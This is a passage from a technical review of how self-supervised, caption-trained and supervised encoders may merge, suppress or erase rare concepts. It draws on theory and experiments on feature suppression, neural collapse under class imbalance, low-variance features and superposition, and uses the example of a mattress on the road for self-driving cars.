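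The encoder that minimizes the loss places rarer clusters farther away. If mattress images form one cluster and all other images form another, the two clusters end up 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) apart, where *p* is the fraction of images that show mattresses. That distance is 2 units when each cluster makes up half of the data and 100 units when mattresses are one in 10,000. The greater distance lets the mattress feature contribute as much variance as a common feature, so step 2 of the worry fails in this case. SimCLR's projector output cannot compensate this way, because SimCLR scales each vector to length 1 before comparing them. No two vectors can then be more than 2 units apart, so a mattress feature present in one in 10,000 images adds at most 0.0004 to the variance.

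Real mattress images would be linked to ordinary road images, because a crop that misses the mattress looks like any other piece of road. HaoChen and colleagues measure such links by conductance, the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves it. If a crop keeps the mattress in view with probability *q*, the cluster of mattress views has conductance 1 − *q* and scores *q* on the scale where a fully separate cluster scores 1. A mattress that appears in 30% of the crops of its images scores 0.3 however rare mattresses are in the dataset, so by this measure small objects are at a disadvantage, but rarity makes no difference.

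The main theorem also requires the embedding to have more than twice as many dimensions as the graph has clusters. A driving dataset may well contain thousands of kinds of scene, which would require thousands of dimensions if each kind formed its own cluster. The theorem also bounds only the average error of a linear probe, which rare objects such as mattresses barely affect.

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, object that the theory needs different photographs to produce identical views fairly often, which practically never happens in datasets of realistic size. Without shared views, every photograph is a separate cluster with eigenvalue 1, and the loss does not favor any eigenvector over another. HaoChen and colleagues agree that the graph of an actual dataset is nearly empty. They rely instead on the graph of all images that could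 occur, and on the ability of neural networks to generalize from a sample. Assuming that networks will generalize is reasonable for parked cars, which appear in great numbers and variety, but less reasonable for mattresses when the training set contains ten of them.

### One direction at a time

Simon and colleagues worked out which directions a network learns in practice, and in what order. They analyzed a linear version of Barlow Twins, a method that pushes the correlation matrix between the two copies' outputs toward the identity matrix. Each output should then agree across the two copies and be uncorrelated with the other outputs. The relevant signal is the covariance between the two copies of the input, with eigenvalues γⱼ. From a small start, the network learns direction *j* at about time

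τⱼ = −log(*s*ⱼ(0)²γⱼ) / 8γⱼ

where *s*ⱼ(0) is the direction's initial singular value. Each direction stays near zero until its time comes and then grows quickly. In the end, every learned direction has the same size in the output correlation matrix, however weak its signal was. Training stops adding directions when the output has no free dimensions left.

This partly reconciles the two theories. As in the two-layer model of Jing and colleagues, the network learns a rare concept late, because the concept's γ is proportional to the variance it contributes. A concept that is ten times rarer takes slightly more than ten times as long to learn, since the logarithm also grows slightly. But once learned, it takes up as much room as a common one, as in the theory of HaoChen and colleagues. Whether the network learns it depends on how long training lasts and how many output dimensions there are. If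 a network learned a feature present in half of all images within one epoch, it would need more than 2,500 epochs to learn a mattress with the same shift. The SimCLR run on ImageNet lasted 100 epochs. With 128 outputs, the mattress would also have to be among the 128 strongest signals in the data.

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-50 encoders trained on the STL-10 photo collection with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and a related method, VICReg. With small initial weights, the eigenvalues rose one after another in clear steps. With ordinary settings the steps blurred, and several directions sometimes grew together, but at any moment the eigenvalues still divided into those that had grown and those that had not. The same steps appeared in the layers before the projector, which the theory does not cover. The theory's predictions of which directions a network would learn were less accurate.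 Even predictions based on the trained network captured only a little over half of the space that its outputs spanned.

The order of learning is therefore well supported, but the figure of 2,500 epochs is only an illustration because it assumes a linear network and equal shifts. A nonlinear network might respond much more strongly to a mattress in a traffic lane than to a common feature, and would then need fewer epochs to learn it. Simon and colleagues did not test rare concepts. Results on data with very unequal classes appear in "How trained encoders perform on rare classes and concepts".

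### Easy features that suppress others

A network can also learn a concept poorly because something else in the image makes matching easy. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied this effect, called feature suppression, in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so a network can match them by color without recognizing any object. SimCLR shifts the colors at random to block this shortcut, and without that step its embeddings are much worse.

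To control the shortcut, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both copies. They found that a few bits of this easy information could suppress other features or even prevent the network from learning them. A few bits are enough because picking one partner out of 4,096 candidates takes only 12 bits, so a 12-bit label shared by the two copies nearly solves the task.

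They also tested images with several handwritten digits on a canvas. When the digits were the same size, SimCLR's accuracy on single digits after training was 98.9% whether the training images had contained one randomly placed digit or eight. But when one of two digits was larger, it suppressed learning of the smaller one, even though every image contained a small digit. A mattress far down the road also looks small, and it is rare as well.

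In driving images, the buildings, weather and parked cars are usually enough to identify a scene, so a mattress on the road is useful for matching only if the batch also contains a nearly identical scene without one. According to Balestriero and colleagues, contrastive losses already concentrate on such difficult pairs, but the batch has to be large enough to contain them. Consecutive video frames from before and after a mattress falls off a truck would be an ideal pair, but random sampling from millions of miles of driving would almost never put them in the same batch.

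*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the minimum of the InfoNCE loss. We therefore cannot tell from the value of the loss whether an encoder has suppressed a feature, and something other than the loss must determine which encoder training produces.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that the loss of features depends on a preference for simple solutions. They studied a linear encoder trained with the spectral loss on data that combine a class feature with many irrelevant ones. If the encoder has too few outputs to represent every feature, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only those with the most variance. When the class feature is not among them, its weight is exactly zero, even though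 other solutions with the same loss retain it. In their model, each image contains just one of the irrelevant features, and each such feature's variance is divided by the number of them, so rarer features rank lower. If a mattress were one of 10,000 such features, it would need 100 times the strength of a feature present in every image to rank equally high. Under the same loss, a separate cluster keeps its eigenvalue at any size, but this linear encoder ranks features by variance because it cannot treat the mattress images as a separate cluster.

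Their experiments with deep networks support the idea that size matters. On small photographs with two random bits attached, widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on ten classes from 34.38% to 76.69%. Accuracy on broader groups of those classes rose only from 86.73% to 97.65%, so suppression mainly affected the finer distinctions. Wider networks are also more capable in other ways, which may explain part of the gain. But Xue and colleagues prove that if augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature and leaves many distinctive irrelevant features untouched, the smallest-weight solution drops the class feature no matter how many dimensions the embedding has. With 15 random bits attached to handwritten digits, larger embeddings did not help.

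In the linear model, the suppressed feature has a weight of exactly zero, so it is absent from the output. It is less certain that a deep network's embedding also loses the feature, because much of the information loss may occur in the projector. The section "Ways to keep rare concepts in the embedding" covers changes to the training loss that counteract suppression.

### What captions leave out

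Many widely used encoders learn from images paired with captions. CLIP, the best-known example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder with a contrastive loss that brings each image close to its own caption. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects feature suppression to an earlier observation that CLIP gives some images with different meanings unreasonably similar embeddings.

The caption takes the place of the second altered copy, and omitting a detail from it is much like cropping that detail out of an image. An image contains far more than its caption mentions, a mismatch that Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. The image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will include. If it gives a lot of weight to a car's color and the caption is only "car", the image and caption vectors end up further apart. Training therefore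 favors an encoder that emphasizes what captions usually mention and represents the rest at a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions.

Researchers trained encoders on captioned images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and color. They kept the images the same and changed only the captions. When the captions always named the digit but named fewer of the other attributes, the encoders became more biased toward the digit and less accurate. The researchers then trained five models, each with captions that always named a different factor, such as color or thickness. Each model became biased toward the factor its captions always named.

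Word counts alone did not explain the bias. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image–caption pairs, words for attributes occur more often than words for objects, yet most models favor objects. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when it is in the picture. That would help a model learn to represent a mattress in a traffic lane if people wrote the captions, because most would mention something so unusual. A caption generated from a car's location and speed would leave it out. However, every image in the digit experiment had a thickness and a color, so the experiment varied how often captions mentioned a feature, not how often it occurred. If a mattress appears in a share *p* of images and captions mention it in a share *q* of those, the covariance between its presence and its mention is *p*(1 − *p*)*q*. Reliable captions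 raise *q*, but they do not make up for a tiny *p* in a network that learns the strongest signals first.

Schrodi and colleagues also measured the bias in 98 existing models by comparing how strongly shared objects and shared attributes affect the similarity of two images. Most models favored objects, but those with a stronger bias were not generally worse at recognizing attributes. Models that were better at recognizing objects also tended to be better at recognizing attributes. An attribute can therefore have little influence on the similarity of two embeddings and still be recognizable from them.

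## How supervised training merges or erases rare classes

If a carmaker pays people to label its images, it can make "mattress" a class alongside "car" and "pedestrian". The loss then penalizes every mattress the classifier gets wrong, so learning to recognize mattresses no longer depends on matching crops or captions. But the loss is still an average over all images, and theory now gives class sizes below which merging the rare classes or dropping them altogether minimizes that average.

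### Neural collapse with equal classes

The pattern that Papyan and colleagues discovered has four parts, which Fang and colleagues list as follows:

- NC1: the embeddings of all training images in a class converge to the class average.
- NC2: measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible.
- NC3: the final stage's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
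- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

The shape in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. For *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(*K* − 1), so with ten classes, each pair is about 96 degrees apart.

This shape limits the number of directions in which the embeddings can vary. Once NC1 is complete, the embeddings occupy only *K* points. The *K* class vectors, measured from the overall average, add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the others, and they span at most *K* − 1 directions. The embeddings vary equally in each of these directions.

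Under NC2, a mattress class of the same size as the others gets as much room in the embedding space as any other class. But if mattresses are labeled "road", complete collapse under NC1 would give them the same embedding as every other road image, even if mattresses were common.

### A model with free embeddings

Nobody can solve for the best weights of a deep network exactly, so theorists simplify. The unconstrained features model keeps only the final stage of the network and treats the embedding of each training image as a list of numbers that training can choose freely. The usual justification is that a large enough network can approximate almost any function. A common version minimizes

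(1/*N*) Σ loss(*Wh*ᵢ + *b*, *y*ᵢ) + (λ_W/2)‖*W*‖² + (λ_H/2)‖*H*‖²

where *h*ᵢ is the embedding of training image *i*, *y*ᵢ is its label and *H* contains all *N* embeddings. The last two terms penalize long weight vectors and long embeddings. They stand in for weight decay, the common practice of shrinking a network's weights slightly at every training step.

Fang and colleagues used fixed limits on the average squared lengths instead of penalties. They proved that with classes of equal size, every optimum of their model has the neural-collapse shape. Real networks were already known to show this pattern, which gave them a reason to try the model on classes of unequal size.

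### The class size at which a class vanishes

The calculation is easiest with squared error and no offsets *b*, the case that *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* solves for any mix of class sizes. At the optimum, each class has a direction of its own, at right angles to the others, so one can work out each class separately. Suppose a class has *n* images, all with the same embedding of length *h*, and a weight vector of length *w* in the same direction. The score for the correct class is *wh*, and the target is 1. The class adds

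(*n*/2*N*)(1 − *wh*)² + (λ_W/2)*w*² + (λ_H/2)*nh*²

to the total. The cheapest way to reach a score *s* costs √(*n*λ_Wλ_H) × *s* in penalties. Raising the score from zero therefore reduces the error at a rate of *n*/*N* and increases the penalties at a rate of √(*n*λ_Wλ_H). As *n* falls, the benefit shrinks faster than the cost, and the two are equal when

*n* = *N*²λ_Wλ_H

At or below this size, the weight vector and the embedding are both exactly zero at the optimum. Above it, the score is 1 − √(*N*²λ_Wλ_H/*n*).

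With a million training images and both penalties set to 0.00001, the threshold is 100 images, which is the size of the mattress class if mattresses appear in one image in 10,000. The score for larger classes is 1 − 10/√*n*.

| Images in the class | Score (target 1) | Length of weight vector | Length of embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 121 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.091 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 3.16 | 0.158 |
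| 10,000 | 0.90 | 9.49 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 17.50 | 0.055 |

The squared length of the embedding is (√*n* − 10)/*n*, which peaks at 400 images. Among classes with at least 400 images, rarer ones have longer embeddings, because lengthening the embeddings of a few images adds little to the penalty. The spectral loss of HaoChen and colleagues similarly places rare clusters farther out. In the supervised case, though, embeddings get shorter as classes shrink below 400 images, and their length reaches zero at 100.

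Near the threshold, a class with more images can have longer embeddings than a class with fewer. For example, the embeddings of a class with 400 images are longer than those of a class with 121. A lemma in the same paper wrongly rules this out. Its formula for the ratio of two lengths has one factor inverted relative to the paper's main theorem, from which the table follows.

Two extensions are worse for rare classes. If the embedding has only *d* dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, every class smaller than the *d*-th largest goes to zero even when the penalties are light. If a second linear layer with the same penalty comes before the scores, the threshold in the example rises to about 126 images, and the score drops from 0.5 to zero at that threshold instead of shrinking gradually with class size.

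### Merging under cross-entropy

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which turns the classifier's scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. Raising the probability of one class lowers that of the others, so one can't solve for each class separately. Fang and colleagues studied the case where every common class has *n*_A images and every rare class has *n*_B. In their numerical solutions, the angles between the weight vectors of the rare classes shrank as the ratio *n*_A/*n*_B grew, and the vectors became identical at a finite ratio. Their proof covers only the limit as the ratio goes to infinity.

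Once the weight vectors are identical, the classifier gives all rare classes the same probability for any given image. Training also no longer keeps the embeddings of different rare classes apart, because moving an embedding then has the same effect on the loss whichever rare class the image belongs to.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold. With λ_Z = √(λ_Wλ_H), the rare classes merge when

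λ_Z > √*n*_B/*N*

Squaring both sides gives *n*_B < *N*²λ_Wλ_H, the same class size as under squared error. The outcome below that size is different, though. Just below it, the rare classes share one embedding, which still differs from those of the common classes. With five common and five rare classes, and before the offsets are added, an image from any rare class gets the same positive score for all five rare classes and an equally large negative score for each common one. The classifier can therefore tell that the object belongs to a rare class, but not which one.

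Merging two classes matters most for a self-driving car when it should respond to them differently, as with fallen cyclists and plastic bags. Merging mattresses with ladders matters less, because the car should brake or steer around the object in either case.

With stronger penalties, the embeddings of the rare classes go to zero while the common classes stay distinct. The rare classes as a group can still be distinguished from the common ones, because no common class has its embeddings at zero. A tool that flagged unusually short embeddings would find the rare classes, at least among the training images. When λ_Z exceeds √*n*_A/*N*, the embeddings of every class go to zero.

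Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, require every number in the embedding to be zero or positive. This is realistic because many networks end the encoder with a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In their version, which has no offsets, a class vanishes when

*n* ≤ *N*²λ_Wλ_H × *K*/(*K* − 1)

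For ten classes, this raises the threshold in the example from 100 images to 111. The rare classes' embeddings go straight to zero without first merging at a nonzero value, and their weight vectors become identical. An image with a zero embedding gets the same probability for every class, including the common ones, so the classifier would not confidently mistake a mattress for clear road. Most real classifiers have offsets, however, which would probably tip the decision toward the common classes.

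### How unequal the classes must be

Fang and colleagues tested their prediction by training two standard network designs, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. They kept three, five or seven classes at full size (5,000 images each in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST) and cut the rest down. Each network trained for 350 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. As the ratio of common to rare class size grew, the average cosine between the rare classes' weight vectors rose until it reached 1. It reached 1 at a lower ratio when more of the classes were common.

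For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the model closely predicted the imbalance ratio at which rare classes merged, although Fang and colleagues had set the model's limits to match lengths measured in the trained networks. Stronger weight decay made the classes merge at a lower ratio. In ResNet-18, they merged only at much higher ratios. With seven common classes, the ratio was 5,000 on CIFAR-10, or one training image per rare class, and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, or two images per rare class.

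Hong and Ling found that rare classes merged at far smaller imbalance ratios, because they used much stronger penalties and applied one of them directly to the embeddings. They trained ResNet-18 for 2,000 epochs on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 in each of five common classes and 100 in each of five rare ones. The theory predicts that the rare classes merge when the penalty on the embeddings, λ_Z, reaches √100/3,000, or 0.0033, and they did merge at that value. The predicted threshold of 0.0045 for three common and seven rare classes also held.

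In another test, they fixed λ_Z at 0.005 and the rare classes at 100 images, and enlarged the five common classes step by step. The rare classes merged when the common ones reached about 300 images, as predicted, so a ratio of three to one can be enough to merge them. But λ_W in this test was 0.05, a hundred times the weight decay that Fang and colleagues used.

The ratio at which classes merge thus ranges from three to several thousand, depending mostly on how strongly training penalizes length. If a fifth of images belong to the class "car" and one in 10,000 to "mattress", the ratio is 2,000. That is within the range, even though a million images would include 100 of mattresses.

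Whether larger datasets help depends on how the penalties change. If the penalties stay fixed and every class grows tenfold, the threshold *N*²λ_Wλ_H grows a hundredfold, so rare classes fall further below it. Hong and Ling prove that the effect of unequal class sizes gradually disappears if engineers instead lower the penalties so that *N*λ_Z stays constant. They observed this in ResNet-18 with common classes twice the size of rare ones: as the common classes grew from 500 to 5,500 images, the angles slowly approached those of equal classes. Engineers rarely penalize embeddings directly, so it is unclear which case is closer to ordinary training.

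### Accuracy can fail before classes merge

A classifier can miss rare classes long before they merge. With six images in each rare FashionMNIST class and 6,000 in each common one, Fang and colleagues measured the following accuracy on new images from the rare classes:

| Common classes | Rare classes | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15.29% | 30.66% |
| 5 | 5 | 20.30% | 34.26% |
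| 7 | 3 | 17.00% | 5.53% |

The lowest accuracy on rare classes, 5.53%, is worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It comes from a ResNet-18 at a ratio of 1,000, although the weight vectors in that setting don't merge until the ratio reaches about 3,000. The network's accuracy across all classes was 66.13%. Fang and colleagues explain that such networks assign many rare images to common classes. The equivalent error in a car would be reporting "clear road" when a rare hazard is ahead.

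They also trained networks on six images of every class, including the common ones. These networks were more accurate on the rare classes than networks trained on 6,000 images of each common class. Both had the same number of rare images, so the added common images made the networks worse at rare classes.

These failures could come from the final classifier rather than the embedding. The classifier's weight vectors tend to be longer for common classes, as in the table for the squared-error example, and this biases predictions toward those classes. A new classifier fitted to the same embeddings might identify the rare classes.

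The evidence for merging has a similar gap. Fang and colleagues measured the angles between weight vectors, and Hong and Ling measured the average scores for each class. Both measures can be identical for two rare classes whose embeddings still differ in a direction that the final stage does not use. In the simplified model, this difference would add to the penalty on the embeddings without reducing the error, so it would disappear. Ordinary weight decay acts only on the weights, so the difference may survive in a real network. The section "How trained encoders perform on rare classes and concepts" covers tests with separate readouts.

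### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious simplification is that its embeddings can vary freely, because it never uses the images. This makes separating a mattress from a road as easy as separating a mattress from a mattress-shaped piece of cardboard. In a real network, a distinctive rare object may stay readable at a class size where the model sets it to zero, while a rare object that resembles a common one may be lost even when its class is well above that size.

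The theorems also describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. Hong and Ling prove that their model has no misleading local optima, but they acknowledge that real networks can behave differently. In their experiments with three common and seven rare classes, all classes collapsed at a λ_Z between 0.0086 and 0.0094, below the predicted 0.0102.

Stopping training earlier could preserve detail within classes, because the network may not yet have mapped all images of a class to one point, but it may also not have learned the rarest classes yet. Hong and Ling cite earlier experiments in which the collapse within classes did not extend to test images.

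Several experiments that support the theory did not test its thresholds for when a class vanishes. Dang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, with between 1,000 and 5,000 per class, and the embeddings approached the predicted right-angled arrangement. But at the penalties they used, the theory predicts that a class would vanish only if it had about one image, or about ten for ResNet-18. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* also reports a close match for a six-layer network trained on classes of 100 to 500 images. The evidence therefore supports the right-angled arrangement better than the prediction that small classes go to zero in an ordinary network.

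### Collapse under supervised contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training extends the contrastive method of matching altered copies of an image by also using class labels. It pulls together all images of the same class and pushes other classes away. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested it on data with only two classes, which is typical of medical screening, where most people are healthy.

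They built three such datasets from nature photographs, one of which paired oaks with another group of plants. They varied the share of the rarer class but kept the total number of images constant. After training a ResNet-50 encoder, they fitted a linear readout on a small set with equal numbers of both classes and tested it on a set balanced the same way, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

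| Share of the rarer class | Plants | Insects | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 62.6% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

The readout was new and balanced, so a final stage biased toward the common class cannot explain these results. The images contained enough information, since a modified loss reached 85.4% on plants with a 1% share (see "Ways to keep rare concepts in the embedding"). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of damage to the embedding than the angles between weight vectors are. It doesn't prove erasure, because the readout was linear and was trained on only 1% as many images as the encoder.

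Mildenberger and colleagues also measured how often an altered copy of an image lay closer to its partner than to any other image. Under heavy imbalance, this share was zero, so the encoder was not only merging two classes but placing nearly all images in one small region. They trace this to the gradient in the last layer, which has an upper limit inversely proportional to the number of same-class images in the batch. When almost the whole batch belongs to one class, the useful part of the training signal becomes tiny and the embeddings contract toward one point.

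Standard measures did not detect the problem. The average distance between images of the same class was close to zero, which normally counts as good, but the distance between classes was just as small. The share of an image's nearest neighbors that belong to its own class was a better measure. Across all datasets and methods, it explained 69% of the variation in readout accuracy, while each standard measure explained less than 5%.

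The score for cross-entropy with extra weight on the rare class also fell on plants, from 81.1% to 60.1%. Supervised contrastive training did worse than this weighted cross-entropy once the rarer class made up less than about 20% of the images. On heart images from the UK Biobank, a large health study, where 4% of cases involved an infarction, contrastive training had an AUC of 61.9%, compared with 72.4% for weighted cross-entropy. On X-rays where 21% of cases had fractures, contrastive training still did better, with 84.8% against 79.8%.

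### Rare details inside a common class

All the thresholds above concern classes with labels of their own. A mattress under the label "road" is exposed to the collapse within classes, which Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) analyze for equally large classes in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They consider a loss that mixes the two kinds of contrastive training:

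*L* = (1 − α)*L*_Sup + α*L*_Self

*L*_Sup pulls together different images of the same class, while *L*_Self only matches copies of the same image. For *m* classes with *n* images each and temperature τ, they prove that images within a class stay distinct at the optimum if and only if

α > (*mn* − 1 + *e*^*q*) / (*mn* − *n* + *ne*^*q*), with *q* = *m*/((*m* − 1)τ)

To apply this to real training, they take *n* to be the number of images per class in a batch. With ten classes and 200 images of each per batch, preventing complete collapse within classes requires α to exceed about 55% at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 0.5% at a temperature of 0.1. A small amount of self-supervised training is therefore enough at low temperatures.

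Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 encoders on 100 ImageNet classes and tested linear readouts on eleven other image datasets. With α = 0, the average variance within classes was 0.014, where the total variance can be at most 1, and average accuracy was 68.00%. With α = 0.5, the variance rose to 0.133 and accuracy to 69.06%. Purely self-supervised training raised the variance to 0.830 but lowered accuracy to 63.06%.

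Near-total collapse within classes thus lowered scores by only about one percentage point. This is probably because Lee and colleagues measured the variance after the projector, while the readouts used the embedding before it, where details can survive. Information about a mattress labelled "road" might also survive there, but the eleven collections test categories such as pets, flowers and food rather than a detail that appears in one in 10,000 training images.

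## Rare features that stay readable at low variance

The fourth step of the worry assumes that tools will miss a concept that contributes little variance. The experiments of Lee and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because the almost complete collapse of some classes lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the assumption more directly in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to output several features of each input and confirmed that the networks output all of them correctly on new inputs. The features still explained very unequal shares of the embeddings' variance.

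### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

The simplest of these networks has 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The first output must copy one of the inputs, which is easy. The second must indicate whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four flips the answer. The remaining inputs are noise. The two features being computed are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. After enough training, the network gets both right on every test input.

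To measure variance explained, Lampinen and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the feature's value:

*R*² = 1 − E‖φ(*x*) − *Wf*(*x*)‖² / E‖φ(*x*)‖²

Here φ(*x*) is the embedding of input *x* with the average subtracted, *f*(*x*) is the value of the feature and *W* contains the fitted weights. They fit *W* on one set of inputs and compute *R*² on another. A linear probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the feature from the embedding, and can give a very different result. In the 512-number example, a probe finds mattresses easily although they explain almost none of the variance.

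The follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the two-output network, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

The order of learning accounts for part of this gap. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's share of the variance keeps growing long afterward, especially while the network is learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, which a regression on the final value misses. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the hard feature's four inputs.

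Another experiment varied how common the features were. The networks had to report two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. They reached perfect accuracy on all four, but the rare features explained less variance than common features of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more gradient updates and are therefore learned earlier. But some of the difference follows from the variance formula. A feature present in 10% of inputs contributes 0.09 times its squared shift, and one present in 50% contributes 0.25 times, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if both moved the embedding equally far.

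This is a clear counterexample to the claim that low variance means lost information. But 10% is a thousand times more common than one in 10,000, and each rare feature had its own labelled output and enough examples for the network to learn it perfectly. An encoder trained on almost no examples of mattresses, or only on examples where they are labelled "road", may not learn to represent them.

### Principal components and interventions

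Engineers often simplify embeddings by keeping only the top principal components, which are the directions with the most variance. A plot of the top two components of the two-output network shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible effect of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't rise above chance until they kept at least four. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components. Compressing a car's embeddings this way to save storage could erase the faint signal for a mattress.

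A probe can also recover information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses a feature, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the typical embeddings with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Shifting embeddings along the hard feature's difference flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test input, but didn't change its answers about the easy feature unless the shift was extremely large. The network therefore uses the low-variance direction to compute its answer about the hard feature.

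They ran this test on the easy and hard features, not on the rare and common ones. For the rare features, though, the final layer's only input is the embedding, so if the network outputs a rare feature perfectly, the final layer must be getting it from the embedding.

The hard feature's two values lie closer together than the easy feature's, so flipping it took a smaller shift. Lampinen and colleagues note that this could make hard features less robust to perturbation. Noise too small to obscure a prominent feature might obscure a weaker one, such as a feature that represents a mattress.

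New classifiers trained on the same embeddings also tended to neglect the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained them on labels that both features predicted equally well, then tested them on inputs where only one feature predicted the label. When both features had been highly predictive in training, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Similarly, if most mattresses in a training set lie next to orange traffic cones, a hazard classifier may learn to recognize the cones and miss a mattress that has no cones beside it, even though the embedding represents the mattress.

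The 2025 paper describes similar problems with comparing networks based on which inputs they place close together. By that measure, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. The paper's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows correct computation on numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for encoding mattresses this way.

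### Where the bias changes direction

Lampinen and colleagues found some exceptions. One involved dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With moderate dropout and Adam, a popular method for updating weights, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one. This happened only once training had fully converged. Before that, the easy feature dominated even though the network had already learned the hard one. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature dominated throughout.

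Another exception occurred with images of single objects that varied in color, texture and shape. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, favored shape, although it was the slowest to learn. Ordinary convolutional networks favored color, the easiest to learn, as expected. But when the images had three objects and only two possible values per property, ResNets gave more variance to color and texture than to shape.

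Variance also depended on details that have little to do with a feature's importance. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that had to appear earlier in the network's output tended to get more variance.

Both exceptions concern how hard a feature is to compute, not how rare it is, so it is unknown whether dropout with Adam would make a rare feature more prominent. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble the earlier stages of their experiments, because these models learn complex tasks and rarely converge fully.

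### More features than dimensions

These networks had only a few features to report. A driving encoder with 2,048 numbers may have to represent many more than 2,048 kinds of object, surface and situation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can do this by giving features overlapping directions, which they call superposition. Their model compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to reconstruct the original:

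*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

A network can store both mattresses and ladders in a single number, *h*, by letting a mattress raise it and a ladder lower it. If *h* is 0.8, the network reconstructs 0.8 for the mattress and −0.8 for the ladder, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. This method fails only when an image contains both objects, because they partly or fully cancel out. If each appears independently in one image in 10,000, both appear in one image in 100 million. That rate would be higher if the same truck sometimes dropped both.

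Suppose mattresses and ladders are each present in a share *p* of images, and the network is scored on squared error and has no offset *b*. If it stores only mattresses, its average error is *p*/3, because the ladder feature's squared value averages 1/3 when a ladder is present. If it stores both in the same dimension, the average error is *p*²/3, which is *p* times as much. When each feature appears in one in 10,000 images, sharing the dimension therefore removes 99.99% of the error caused by leaving ladders out.

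Without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues' linear model gains nothing from having features share dimensions, so it keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. Results about linear encoders, such as Xue and colleagues' finding of weights that are exactly zero, may therefore overstate what a nonlinear network loses.

Large embeddings can hold many overlapping features. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so one feature barely interferes with another. But features stored this way outnumber the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so an engineer cannot find them all by examining the low-variance directions one by one.

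### When the rarest feature loses its place

A model can also drop a feature because it is rare. Elhage and colleagues trained their model to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time. The five directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved toward it and left it less space. Past a certain point, the pentagon abruptly changed to two pairs of opposite directions, and the rarest feature's vector went to zero.

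Two dimensions can hold four features with almost no error, because opposite directions cause no error when only one feature is present. With five features in a pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbors, so whenever one feature appears, the model's output also includes a small amount of its neighbors. Keeping the fifth feature therefore adds error every time one of the other four appears, while dropping it adds error only when the fifth appears.

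If all five features are equally common and there is no offset, the regular pentagon has about 4.5% less error than dropping one feature. If the fifth is half as common as the others, the regular pentagon has about 72% more error than dropping it. Training can delay the switch to four features by bending the pentagon and using the offset to suppress small false readings, but a rare enough feature still ends up at zero.

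A network can thus store more features when most objects are absent from most images, but a feature that is much rarer than the others risks being left out. For example, a feature for mattresses is at a disadvantage if it competes for limited space with one for parked cars, which appear far more often.

### The regime of language models

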